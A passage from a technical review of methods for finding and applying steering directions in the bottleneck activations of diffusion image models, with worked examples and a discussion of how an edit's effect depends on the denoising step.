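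| Principal components | A collection of generated images | Unnamed directions that apply to all images |
| Jacobian of the noise prediction | One image and the network's derivatives | Unnamed directions, often for small regions |
| Pulled-back metric | One noisy image and the network's derivatives | Unnamed changes to the noisy image itself |
| Concept-aligned sparse autoencoder | Stored activations, 1,000 photographs and a pair of phrases | A few features for each concept |
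| Transfer from a GAN | A trained GAN for the same kind of picture | One network that covers many controls |

### Averaging labelled examples

The simplest method is subtraction. Generate $n$ faces that smile and $n$ that don't, record the bottleneck activations at every step, and take the mean difference:

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(q_i^{+}-q_i^{-}\right).$$

Here $q_i^{+}$ belongs to a smiling face and $q_i^{-}$ to a face without a smile. The sum is the same however the faces are paired. The formula also works if $q$ is the starting noise $x_T$ instead of the bottleneck activations, and Haas and colleagues compared the two. In h-space the smile direction settled after a few labelled examples, whereas in $x_T$ a similar result took more than 200. They judged this by eye, but the gap is large.

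One reason is probably that averaging has to remove more randomness from $x_T$ than from the bottleneck. Each of the 196,608 entries of $x_T$ is a random number with variance 1, so the difference between two averages of 200 images still contains a random vector of length about 44, a tenth of the length of a single noise image. The bottleneck has a sixth as many entries, and the encoder has presumably filtered out much of the noise unrelated to what the picture shows.

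Haas and colleagues labelled generated faces with a classifier, which scored them for 40 attributes, and a second network, which estimated the pose of the head. The highest- and lowest-scoring faces formed the two groups, which gave directions for smiling, age, gender, glasses and turning the head. They also used real pictures of 100 people, each with a neutral face and with several expressions. They obtained the activations for these pictures by DDIM inversion, and the resulting directions for expressions such as surprise worked on generated faces.

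The mean difference doesn't always work so well. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) steered an ImageNet model towards the kuvasz, a large white dog breed. When they used the mean difference as the vector, a classifier classified only 6.2 per cent of the images as a kuvasz, and many showed a dog standing in the same profile. A direction from their own method raised the share to 30.5 per cent and produced more varied poses.

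The method uses a recursive feature machine, a classifier that learns over several rounds to separate the target class from everything else. After each round, the procedure finds the directions in activation space along which the classifier's output changes fastest and gives them more weight in the next round. The steering vector combines the top few directions from the final round.

A simplified case shows why this can beat subtraction. Suppose the activations of both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and let $\delta$ be the difference between their means. Subtraction gives $\delta$, but the odds of the target class rise fastest along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. If $\delta=(1,1)$ and the activations have a variance of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the better direction is $(1/9,\,1)$. The first coordinate gets less weight because it varies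 a lot within each class, as a dog's pose might.

The comparison covers only one breed, the hardest of the four ImageNet classes that Wang and colleagues tried. They also usually add their vectors one block before the bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, directions for that 8 × 8 encoder block produced the target class in 97.9 per cent of images, while directions for the 4 × 4 bottleneck did so in 47.4 per cent. So the bottleneck isn't the best place for every kind of direction, though it gave the best results in Asyrp's layer sweep.

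### Removing one attribute from another

Two groups of labelled images usually differ in more than the label. In the CelebA data, 97 per cent of the blond people are women, so a "blond" direction can also encode gender, as Wang and colleagues point out. Haas and colleagues found that their direction for glasses also made people look older.

They remove such side effects by projection. To take direction $v_2$ out of direction $v_1$, subtract the part of $v_1$ that lies along $v_2$:

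$$v_{1\perp2}=v_1-\frac{\langle v_1,v_2\rangle}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2 .$$

Suppose h-space had only three dimensions, with glasses at $(3,1,2)$ and gender at $(1,1,0)$. The inner product is $3+1+0=4$ and the squared length of the gender vector is 2, so the formula subtracts gender twice:

$$(3,1,2)-2\,(1,1,0)=(1,-1,2).$$

The inner product of the result with gender is $1-1+0=0$. The vector has also shortened from 3.7 to 2.4, so the edit may need a greater strength.

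With several unwanted attributes, removing them one after another can go wrong. Let age be $(1,0,0)$. Taking it out of $(1,-1,2)$ leaves $(0,-1,2)$, whose inner product with gender is $-1$, so some gender has come back with the opposite sign. Haas and colleagues therefore remove all the unwanted directions at once. They put them into the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute

$$v=\left[I-V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}\right]v_0 .$$

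In the example this gives $(0,0,2)$, which is perpendicular to both age and gender.

To test the method, they edited 100 random faces along each of five directions and repeated this with ten sets of random seeds. CLIP scored each attribute before and after the edit by comparing the image with phrases such as "A person wearing glasses" and "A person". The table gives the change in the intended attribute and the largest change in any of the other four.

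| Edit | Intended change, original | Largest side effect, original | Intended change, projected | Largest side effect, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

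The original glasses direction changed age twice as much as it changed glasses. Projection reduced its effect on age from 0.68 to 0.13 and on gender from 0.66 to 0.07. The intended attribute changed most in only two of the five edits before projection, but in all five afterwards. Projection also made the edits weaker overall, which explains a little of the drop in unintended changes. The gender edit, for instance, lost 40 per cent of its intended effect, but its effect on age fell much further, from 0.58 to 0.08.

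The glasses edit also shows a limit of projection, since its effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, almost as much as its effect on glasses. Projection makes two vectors perpendicular in activation space, but the decoder is nonlinear, so an edit along one can still affect the other attribute. The measured "hat" direction is also only an estimate. The scoring may contribute too, because the phrases for glasses and hats both begin with "A person wearing", and CLIP may not fully distinguish them.

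### Principal components

Without labels, one can look for the directions in which images differ most. Haas and colleagues generated random faces and stored the bottleneck activations of each at every denoising step. For each step separately, they flattened the activations into vectors of 32,768 numbers and ran principal component analysis (PCA). The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. Their $j$th editing direction consists of the $j$th component from every step.

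Several of these components have a clear meaning, such as pose, gender, age and smiling. They mostly change the whole face. Smiling was the only local change that Haas and colleagues observed, and they found no component for closing the eyes. This is expected because a feature that covers only a few pixels contributes little to the variation between faces.

(PCA determines a component only up to its sign, and two components that explain similar amounts of variation can swap places from one step to the next. Anyone reimplementing the method should check that the components of neighbouring steps match before joining them together.)

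Someone still has to look at the edited images and name each direction. *SCALEX* (2025), which searches diffusion models for concepts on a large scale, criticises PCA and the Jacobian methods described next for depending on this manual inspection.

### The directions that change one image most

The missing local edits came from a method that needs only one image. Haas and colleagues looked for small changes to the bottleneck that alter the network's output as much as possible. The Jacobian describes how the predicted noise responds to the bottleneck:

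$$J_t=\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t)}{\partial h_t}=U_t\Sigma_tV_t^{\top}.$$

The right-hand side is its singular value decomposition. The columns of $V_t$ are perpendicular directions in h-space, and the singular values in $\Sigma_t$ measure how strongly the output responds to each. With $x_t$ held fixed, the predicted clean image $P_t$ is a fixed multiple of the predicted noise plus a constant, so the directions with the largest singular values also change $P_t$ most.

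For the face model $J_t$ has 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns, or 6.4 billion entries for one image at one step. Power iteration finds the leading directions without ever storing this matrix:

1. Start with a random vector $v$ in h-space.
2. Compute $J_tv$, the rate at which the output changes as the bottleneck moves along $v$. Automatic differentiation gives this directly.
3. Take the inner product of the output with $J_tv$, treat $J_tv$ as a constant, and differentiate with respect to $h_t$. The result is $J_t^{\top}J_tv$.
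4. Scale it to length one and return to step 2.

Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along a singular direction by the square of its singular value. If the largest singular value is twice the next, the part along the leading direction grows four times as much as the part along the next in each round, and about a million times as much over ten rounds. To find several directions, the algorithm updates several vectors at once and keeps them perpendicular.

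Haas and colleagues found directions that opened and closed the eyes, raised the eyebrows and moved the mouth. They computed each direction at a single denoising step but added it at every step. Although each direction came from one face, it had a similar effect on others. The calculation only measures how much the output changes, so a direction with a large effect will not necessarily be meaningful to a viewer.

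### Keeping the edit inside one region

A user who wants to change only the mouth can supply a mask $M$ that is 1 over the mouth and 0 elsewhere. Haas and colleagues multiply the predicted noise by this mask before computing the Jacobian. Power iteration then finds the directions that change the mouth most. But this method ignores changes outside the mask, so a direction that turns the whole face into someone else's can still rank highly if it changes the mouth enough.

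Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis*, separate changes shared across regions of a picture from changes specific to one region. They divide the picture into regions and compute the 50 leading directions for each, weighted by their singular values. They estimate 30 shared directions from all the regions together, subtract the shared part, and take the five strongest remaining directions for each region, perpendicular to those 30. The algorithm repeats the two estimates until they converge. In their examples, shared directions changed gender or altered the eyes and mouth together, while a region's own directions closed the eyes or reddened the lips.

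They tested the method on 5,000 CelebA-HQ photographs. Their measure of locality divides the size of the change outside the region by the size of the change inside it, so lower is better. The area outside is usually much larger, so the ratio can be well above 1 even when every pixel changes equally. For a region covering a twentieth of the picture, it would be 4.4.

| Method | Close eyes | Smile | Red lips | Gaze |
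|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asyrp | 3.95 | 4.32 | 3.75 | 6.04 |
| Jacobian of the whole image | 5.18 | 4.30 | 6.61 | 4.05 |
| Jacobian of the region | 3.66 | 3.62 | 4.32 | 3.53 |
| Region, shared part removed | 2.87 | 2.73 | 3.26 | 3.07 |

Removing the shared part improved locality for all four edits. For smiles, it also raised the face-recognition similarity to the original from 0.72 to 0.78, compared with 0.57 for Asyrp. But none of the scores measures whether the eyes closed or the lips turned red, so an edit that does too little can score well on identity. In the sample images Kouzelis and colleagues show, their edits take effect, while the whole-image method fails to close the eyes fully. They reimplemented that method because its code was not yet public, and they used the same nominal strength of 50 for every method, which may not produce equally strong edits.

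### Pulling the metric back to the noisy image

The method of Haas and colleagues differentiates the decoder. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, differentiate the encoder instead. They wanted to know which changes to $x_t$ matter to the picture's content. Ordinary distance between noisy images is a poor guide, because most of what it measures is noise. They therefore measure a small change $v$ to the noisy image by how far it moves the bottleneck:

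$$\lVert v\rVert_{\text{pb}}^2=v^{\top}J^{\top}Jv,\qquad J=\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

In differential geometry this is called a pullback metric, because it pulls the notion of distance back from one space to another. Park and colleagues assume that straight-line distance is meaningful in h-space, based on how Asyrp's vectors scale and add. Power iteration again finds the leading directions, each of which consists of a vector $v_i$ in the space of noisy images and a matching vector $u_i$ in h-space.

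The edit changes the noisy image rather than the bottleneck, and does so at a single step, so it is a relative of activation addition rather than an example of it. Adding $v$ to $x_t$ directly sometimes left noise in the result. Park and colleagues instead add the change that $v$ causes in the noise prediction:

$$\tilde x_t=x_t+\gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t+v)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\right].$$

This gave cleaner images, though the researchers say they don't yet understand why. Random vectors degraded the picture, but when the same vectors were first projected onto the 50 leading directions, they changed things like pose without distorting the image. So vectors throughout the 50-dimensional space can make meaningful changes without damaging the image, not just a few well-chosen ones. Finding 50 directions takes three to four minutes on one RTX 3090 graphics card, and finding three takes about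 ten seconds.

Each of these directions is specific to one image. To use one on another image, Park and colleagues take the matching vector $u_i$ in h-space, project it onto the leading directions of the second image, and convert the result back into a change to the noisy image. This worked consistently at $t=T$, the start of the run. At $0.6T$ it gave unsatisfactory edits, because by then the leading directions of different images had diverged. A direction can also change more than one attribute. In one example, adding a beard turned a woman into a man, which Park and colleagues attribute to how few bearded women there are in the training data.

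One could instead pull the metric back from the finished image, which is what people see. As *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, however, this requires derivatives through the whole chain of denoising steps, perhaps 100, at every point of interest. Stopping at the bottleneck takes only half a pass through the network. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) also derives a metric for the space of noisy images without training an additional network.

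### Learning directions without labels

*Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the pullback method, averages the directions found for individual images to get directions for all images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues object in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) that this averaging fails for many interesting attributes, and that strong edits require repeated small moves, with a new Jacobian computed for each.

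Another method trains a network to propose directions. For each training example, the procedure picks one of $K$ directions and a strength at random, then generates two images from the same starting noise, one with the direction added at that strength and one without. A second network takes both images and predicts which direction and strength produced the difference. Training both networks together favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart.

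The easiest effects to tell apart may be meaningless patterns. When Zhang and colleagues penalised only the size of the change in an experiment on handwritten digits, the network pushed every image towards some fixed pattern. They therefore added a discriminator, a third network that learns to distinguish shifted images from unshifted ones, and trained the proposing network to fool it. Asyrp's shortcut of computing the loss at each step separately didn't work here, so they differentiated through the whole denoising run. To fit this into memory, they ran the process twice and kept the intermediate results of only one step at a time. As with PCA, a person has to interpret the directions afterwards.

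*Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* finds directions without images, deriving them from the pretrained weights of the self-attention layers. It adapts a technique that factorises the weight matrices of GANs.

### Sparse features

He and colleagues attribute the side effects of Asyrp's smile vector to the several components it mixes. Their method, CASL, first breaks the activations into smaller pieces with a sparse autoencoder. Each of the 64 positions in the bottleneck supplies a vector $h$ of 512 numbers. The encoder turns it into a much longer list of features $z$, and the decoder reconstructs the original as $\hat h$. Training minimises

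$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The second term penalises feature activity, so the network learns to use few features at a time. With 65,536 features, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.993 to the original, and only about 1 per cent of the features had an average activity above the threshold.

The features have no names at this point. For each concept, He and colleagues train a linear map from the features to a change in the bottleneck, $\Delta h=Wz+b$, with the same kind of CLIP loss as Asyrp. They then keep only the $k$ features with the largest weights, usually just one, and steer with

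$$\Delta h=W(\alpha\odot z),$$

where $\alpha$ holds the chosen strength for those features and zero for all others. Unlike a fixed vector, this edit is proportional to how active a feature already is at each position. Where the feature is inactive, it adds nothing.

To check the choice of features, they trained simple classifiers on them. A classifier using only the top feature for smiling identified smiling faces with 67 per cent accuracy (chance is 50), and one using the top 16 reached 99 per cent. The paper reports accuracy above 93 per cent for all concepts with 16 features, but its table gives 82 per cent for "big nose" and 86 for "young". Fewer features worked better for editing. Adding features made the edit less precise, while strengthening one feature left the precision roughly constant.

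CASL's advantage in precision over Asyrp and the other editing methods is clearest for smiles. It also scored highest on the other four attributes, but by 0.03 to 0.13. With 32 images per attribute and the reported spread, the standard errors are about 0.1 to 0.3, so these differences could easily be due to chance. CASL adds its shift only once in the denoising run, while the other methods kept their usual settings. This may explain some of its better identity scores.

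(The description of the training is inconsistent. The main text has 128 times as many features as channels and activations from 50 steps, while the appendix gives a factor of 32 and, in one place, a single fixed step. Anyone repeating the work should check the code.)

### Borrowing controls from a GAN

StyleGAN, a well-known face GAN, already has thousands of internal channels, some of which control one visible feature each. Sun and colleagues transfer these controls to h-space. An existing method groups channels with similar effects, and a vision-language model or a person discards the groups without a clear meaning. The transfer then works as follows:

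1. Find a StyleGAN code that approximates a photograph. Generate one image from this code and a second with one channel changed.
2. Add the same noise to the photograph and to both GAN images, and run all three through the U-Net's encoder.
3. Scale the three bottleneck activations to length one, which places them on a sphere. Call them $p_N$ for the photograph, $p_R$ for the unedited GAN image and $p_V$ for the edited one.
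4. Find the direction on the sphere that leads from $p_R$ to $p_V$, and carry it over to $p_N$.

With $c=\langle p_R,p_V\rangle$, the direction in step 4 is

$$e_R=\frac{p_V-c\,p_R}{\sqrt{1-c^2}} .$$

As in the glasses example, this projection removes from $p_V$ the part that lies along $p_R$. The angle between $p_V$ and $p_R$ gives the distance to travel.

Comparing the two GAN images with each other isolates the edit. A direct move from $p_N$ to $p_V$ would be simpler, but the GAN never reproduces the photograph exactly, and the move would include that error even if no channel had changed.

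A single network then learns to predict the carried-over direction for all the chosen channels from the channel change, the step number and the photograph's bottleneck activations. Sun and colleagues tested it on faces, animals and cars. On a measure of how far an edit spreads beyond its target, it scored 0.08 for faces and 0.06 for cars, compared with 0.18 and 0.19 for Asyrp. The approach needs a good GAN for the subject and can only transfer controls that the GAN has.

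### Less orderly pictures, and who scores the edits

Most of these results come from faces. Haas and colleagues also applied PCA and the Jacobian method to models of churches and bedrooms, where the directions changed the pictures but were harder to interpret. Alignment probably matters a great deal. In a cropped and centred portrait, the mouth always falls on the same few positions of the 8 × 8 grid, so an average or a principal component can represent "mouth", whereas a church tower may be anywhere in the picture. Specifying a region seems to help. Kouzelis and colleagues did this and found directions that changed a church's windows or the ground in front of it, which they could reuse on other churches.

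Edits are hard to score even for faces. CASL, like Asyrp, uses CLIP both to train its edits and to score them, though CASL's precision measure relies on a separate attribute classifier. In the projection experiment, Haas and colleagues labelled faces with a classifier and scored the edits with CLIP. This is sounder, but both networks may have learned the same associations, for example between glasses and age. Wang and colleagues scored the same ImageNet pictures with three classifiers and got success rates between 71.8 and 75.8 per cent, so the choice of classifier made little difference.

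## Why does the same vector act differently early and late in denoising?

A vector's effect depends heavily on when the sampler adds it. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) strengthened a "cartoon" feature at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion. In the early steps, this rearranged the scene but didn't make it look like a cartoon. In the middle steps, it made the image look like a cartoon without changing the layout, and in the last steps it changed only fine texture.

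The same vector acts differently early and late partly because the sampler determines different features of the picture at different noise levels. Later steps also process an early change repeatedly, and the bottleneck's representation changes as the noise falls.

### Coarse features, content and clean-up

The usual division of the denoising run into stages comes from a paper about training, *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*. In it, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments to find out which noise levels a model learns the most from. They measured the noise level by the signal-to-noise ratio, $a_t/(1-a_t)$.

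In the first experiment, they noised one photograph twice and a second photograph once, and compared the results by LPIPS. With little noise, the two copies of the first photograph looked alike, but neither looked like the copy of the second. The LPIPS distances for same and different photographs converged as the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 1 to 0.01, so noise hides the recognisable content in this range. In the second experiment, they noised a photograph to some level and let a trained model denoise it. Below a ratio of 0.01, the new picture shared only coarse features with the original, such as its overall colours. Between 0.01 and 1 it shared recognisable content, and above 1 it was almost identical.

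Choi and colleagues called these ranges the coarse, content and clean-up stages. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the coarse stage runs from $t=1000$ to about 675, the content stage from there to about 260, and the clean-up stage covers the rest. The boundaries are powers of ten that Choi and colleagues read off by eye, so they are approximate. They also come from pixel models, and a model that works on compressed latents may have different ones. Training results give some indirect support for these stages. When Choi and colleagues reduced the weight of the clean-up stage, the FID on FFHQ fell from 7.86 to 6.92.

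### When can a push still change the outcome?

A particular feature, such as whether the picture shows a cat or a dog, often seems to become fixed within a few steps, which three broad stages don't explain. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) explains this with an idea from physics. For a data set of just two points, −1 and 1, the sampler pulls every value towards 0 at high noise. Once $\sqrt{a_t}$ exceeds 0.644, at about $t=293$ on the usual schedule, 0 becomes unstable and the sampler pulls each value towards one point or the other. The rule is still symmetric, but each run has to break the symmetry by going to one side. Small random fluctuations near this threshold grow, whereas those well before or after it die away.

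A slightly more realistic example uses two clusters. Let half the data follow a normal distribution around −1 and half around 1, both with standard deviation 0.2. After noising, the clusters are centred on $\pm\sqrt{a_t}$ and each has variance $v_t=0.04\,a_t+1-a_t$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a noisy value $x_t$ belongs to the right-hand cluster:

$$P(\text{right}\mid x_t)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-2\sqrt{a_t}\,x_t/v_t\right)} .$$

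With an exact network and very small steps, this is also the probability that the random sampler ends up on the right. The third and fourth columns of the table give that probability for a value at the centre of the left-hand cluster, $x_t=-\sqrt{a_t}$, before and after a single push of 0.5 to the right.

The last column is for the deterministic sampler, DDIM. In one dimension its paths can't cross, so a value left of 0 ends on the left. So the push switches exactly the left-bound runs that are between −0.5 and 0 at that step.

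| $t$ | $\sqrt{a_t}$ | Random sampler, no push | Random sampler, pushed | Left-bound DDIM runs switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.02 | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 700 | 0.08 | 50% | 52% | 38% |
| 500 | 0.28 | 46% | 53% | 38% |
| 400 | 0.44 | 38% | 52% | 38% |
| 300 | 0.63 | 22% | 43% | 36% |
| 200 | 0.81 | 3% | 20% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.95 | under 1% | under 1% | 12% |

With the random sampler, a single push has the most effect at around $t=300$, where it adds 22 percentage points. At $t=900$ it adds less than one, because the fresh noise added in later steps overwhelms it. DDIM adds no fresh noise, and an early push works as well as any later one. With both samplers, a push stops having an effect late in the run.

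This limits what follows from the main experiment of Raya and Ambrogioni. They started the sampler late, with pure noise at a lower $t$ than usual, on five image collections. The FID stayed roughly constant up to a certain point and then worsened sharply. The early steps therefore contribute little to the quality of a whole set of images. They can still decide which image a particular DDIM run produces, and that is what matters for steering. (Kwon and colleagues switch to a random sampler only in the last part of the run, so the switch should do little to undo their early edits.)

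The example also explains why coarse features come first. If two kinds of picture differ by 0.2 in each of $n$ colour values, their averages are $0.2\sqrt n$ apart. With $n=100$ this distance is 2, as in the example. With $n=10{,}000$ it is 20, and at $t=700$ a typical left-hand picture has only a 20 per cent chance of ending on the right, compared with 50 per cent in the table. The sampler therefore settles a difference earlier when it covers more of the picture.

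Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, prove a general version for mixtures of many clusters. Their test adds noise to a picture up to a chosen level and then denoises it. A brown cat might become a cat of another colour after moderate noising, and a different animal after more. They show that, for suitable mixtures, the result is close to a random draw from the larger group (all cats) over a range of noise levels. The ends of this range depend on the logarithm of the distances between clusters. In one of their simulations, the clusters lie at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. As the noising time increases, a value first returns to its own cluster, then to either cluster in its nearby pair, and finally to any of the four.

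The same test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 compared the features of 250 pictures of cars before and after, using CLIP for the labels. Agreement on the background fell by 25 per cent between 480 and 490 noising steps out of 500, and agreement on the car's size fell by 15 per cent between 470 and 490. Colour changed less abruptly, between 450 and 470. For portraits of laboratory technicians, in a run of 100 steps, agreement on gender fell from over 80 per cent at step 80 to about 50 per cent at step 84. This implies that the model mostly determines the gender in such a portrait within a few steps, fairly early in generation.

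The theory covers features that fall into separate groups. Li and Chen say it doesn't apply to continuous features such as colour, height or orientation. Many popular steering targets, including age and the width of a smile, are continuous, so we shouldn't expect a sharp window for them.

Later work has mostly made the theory more general. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) drops the assumptions about the shape of the clusters and extends the result to language models, where the test is to cut off the end of a text and generate it again. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that class uncertainty changes most in the same window. *Adaptive Path Integral Diffusion* (2025) adds that the switch is gradual in low dimensions, as in the table above.

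*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that runs split into different kinds of picture at nearly the same time as it becomes impossible to denoise a patch from its immediate surroundings alone. Near that time, the network needs information from almost the whole image. The bottleneck, with its 8 × 8 grid, is well suited to combining such information, so a vector added there may have particular influence around then. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

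### What do the later steps do with a change?

An early edit passes through the encoder again at every later step. The earlier discussion of Asyrp's theorem left open how the network responds: it might ignore the displacement of the image or remove it completely. Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, work out the answer for a simplified case in which the training images follow a single normal distribution. If something displaces $x_t$ by $e$ along a principal component with variance $\lambda$, the finished image moves by

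$$\Delta x_0=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{1-a_t+\lambda a_t}}\;e .$$

If real images never vary in a direction, $\lambda=0$ and the later steps remove the displacement entirely. For very large $\lambda$, the formula approaches $e/\sqrt{a_t}$, the result for an unresponsive network. For values of $\lambda$ in between, the result depends on the step. With $\lambda=100$, as for a feature of the overall layout, a displacement grows 9.9-fold if it occurs at $t=900$ and hardly at all at $t=100$. With $\lambda=0.01$, as for fine detail, it shrinks to a tenth of its original size at $t=900$ and to three tenths at $t=100$.

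A steering vector usually acts over many steps. Suppose it shifts the noise prediction by the same $\delta$ along one component at each step, in both terms of the DDIM rule. Each step then displaces the image by the small amount $c_t\delta$ from the discussion of Asyrp. Multiplying by the factor above and adding up over many small steps gives the total change, here in standard deviations of the feature and without its sign:

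$$\delta\left[\operatorname{arsinh}\frac{r_{\text{start}}}{\sqrt\lambda}-\operatorname{arsinh}\frac{r_{\text{end}}}{\sqrt\lambda}\right],\qquad r_t=\sqrt{\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}} .$$

The table applies this to the three stages of Choi and colleagues, whose boundaries lie at $r=10$ and $r=1$.

| Variance of the feature | Coarse stage | Content stage | Clean-up stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (layout) | 2.6 δ | 0.8 δ | 0.1 δ |
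| 1 | 2.8 δ | 2.1 δ | 0.9 δ |
| 0.01 (fine detail) | 2.8 δ | 2.3 δ | 3.0 δ |

In the coarse stage, the same shift moves large and small features about equally, relative to how much they normally vary. In the clean-up stage, it moves fine detail thirty times as far as layout. So a vector added late can still have a strong effect, but mostly on texture.

The calculation assumes that a vector at the bottleneck shifts the noise prediction equally at every step, which a real U-Net won't do exactly. A single normal distribution also describes the images well only at high noise. Wang and Vastola found that their solution tracked a CIFAR-10 model for roughly the first 20 of 51 steps. Using it in place of 40 per cent of that model's steps made no noticeable difference, but on CelebA-HQ, replacing more than 20 per cent visibly distorted the faces.

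After that, the picture behaves more like the two clusters, where a small push can move a run to the other side and the following steps widen the gap. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this process in trained networks, where a brief instability starts a pattern and the rest of the denoising run amplifies it.

### Does the vector keep its meaning?

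So far we have assumed that the vector represents the same feature at every denoising step, but this may not be true. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports that a diffusion model represents concepts differently across U-Net blocks and denoising steps.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, measured how well activations at one point in denoising predict those at the next. They recorded what the cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion 1.5's bottleneck adds at six points in a 50-step run, and fitted a linear map from each point to the next. These maps explained 67 per cent of the variance at the later points. Assuming that the activations stay the same worked substantially worse. Much of the content is therefore still there ten steps later, but it is represented differently. If $W$ is the fitted map, a vector $v$ at one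 point corresponds to $Wv$ at the next, so the unchanged $v$ may represent something slightly different there.

The features also become more specific as denoising proceeds. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate sparse autoencoders at the first, middle and last steps and labelled each feature with the objects it responds to. The average similarity between the labels of different features fell from 0.43 at the first step to 0.34 at the last, so an early feature is more likely than a late one to represent a loose group of objects.

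How much the denoising step matters for steering probably depends on the model. Kwon and colleagues' smile vectors still worked after being averaged over the steps, and Haas and colleagues' directions, each found at a single step, worked throughout the run. But both results come from aligned faces, where the bottleneck activations may change less across steps than in a general-purpose image model.

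### Stage-by-stage interventions in Stable Diffusion

Tinaz and colleagues directly tested when a vector at the bottleneck can change a text-to-image model's output. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 DDIM steps. Like Yeung and colleagues, they worked on what the bottleneck's cross-attention layer adds, and only in the pass with the prompt. Each of their autoencoders turned the 1,280 channels at a position into 5,120 features, with at most 20 active at once.

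To name the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and used other networks to outline and label the objects in them. They labeled a feature "dog" if the area where it was active matched the outline of a dog closely enough. They then divided the denoising run, which goes from time 1 (noise) to 0 (finished image), into early (1 to 0.6), middle (0.6 to 0.2) and final (0.2 to 0) stages, and intervened in one stage at a time.

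The first kind of intervention was meant to move an object into a chosen quarter of the picture. It added the object's feature vectors at the positions in that quarter and subtracted them everywhere else. A segmentation network then located the object's centre. This test covered ten objects and all four quarters. The second kind added a style vector at every position, and an edit counted as a success if it raised the CLIP similarity between the picture and the concept by any amount. This test covered 1,000 prompts and three concepts (cartoon, painting, and sea and sand).

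| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | Style similarity rose | Average rise | Change in the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

(The running text of the appendix swaps the early and final success rates for style. The figures here are from its table, where the averages agree with the individual rows.)

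The layout result fits the theory well, since the position of a large object is a coarse feature. But the strength was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so some of the drop from 80 to 35 per cent could come from the lower strength. That difference is unlikely to explain everything, because the middle-stage edits already distorted the picture, and the final ones did no better than chance at more than twice the middle-stage strength.

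For style, the strengths were nearly equal (8, 10 and 10), but the choice of features favoured the middle step. Tinaz and colleagues picked the three style features at that step, then took the features with the most similar labels at the other steps, so an early feature labelled "painting" may be a worse painting feature. The criterion is also lenient, since a random change to the picture would presumably raise the similarity about half the time. The clearest evidence is in the last two columns, where middle-stage edits raised similarity three times as much as early ones while changing the picture far less.

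In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) studied timing by switching prompts during denoising rather than editing activations. They started with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and at some step replaced it with "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model then judged whether the finished picture showed the concept. They tested about 800 combinations of concept and context in five models, including two U-Nets, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL.

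Weather, season, time of day, colour and style needed the earliest switch, followed by age and gender. Accessories could be added latest. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding an accessory worked 70 per cent of the time with 58 per cent of the run remaining, and half the time with 46 per cent remaining. The latest workable switch also depended on context, so it isn't fixed even for one concept in one model. A horse in a living room needed an earlier switch than a cat, and a baby could be added later at a playground than at a bus stop.

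The order agrees with the coarse-to-fine account, but the results for style seem to conflict. Tinaz and colleagues had most success changing style in the middle stage, while Sammani and colleagues found that it is fixed early. Sammani and colleagues kept the new prompt until the end, so their test shows the latest useful starting point but not whether the early or the later steps produced the change. Tinaz and colleagues stopped steering after each stage, so an early style edit had to last through 30 more steps under the original prompt. Their lenient criterion may also have counted middle-stage changes that the vision-language model would have rejected.

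### Readable, changeable and visible

Papers often describe a feature as "emerging" at a certain step. This can mean that a probe can detect it in the activations, that an edit can still change it, or that a person can see it in the picture, and these are true at different steps.

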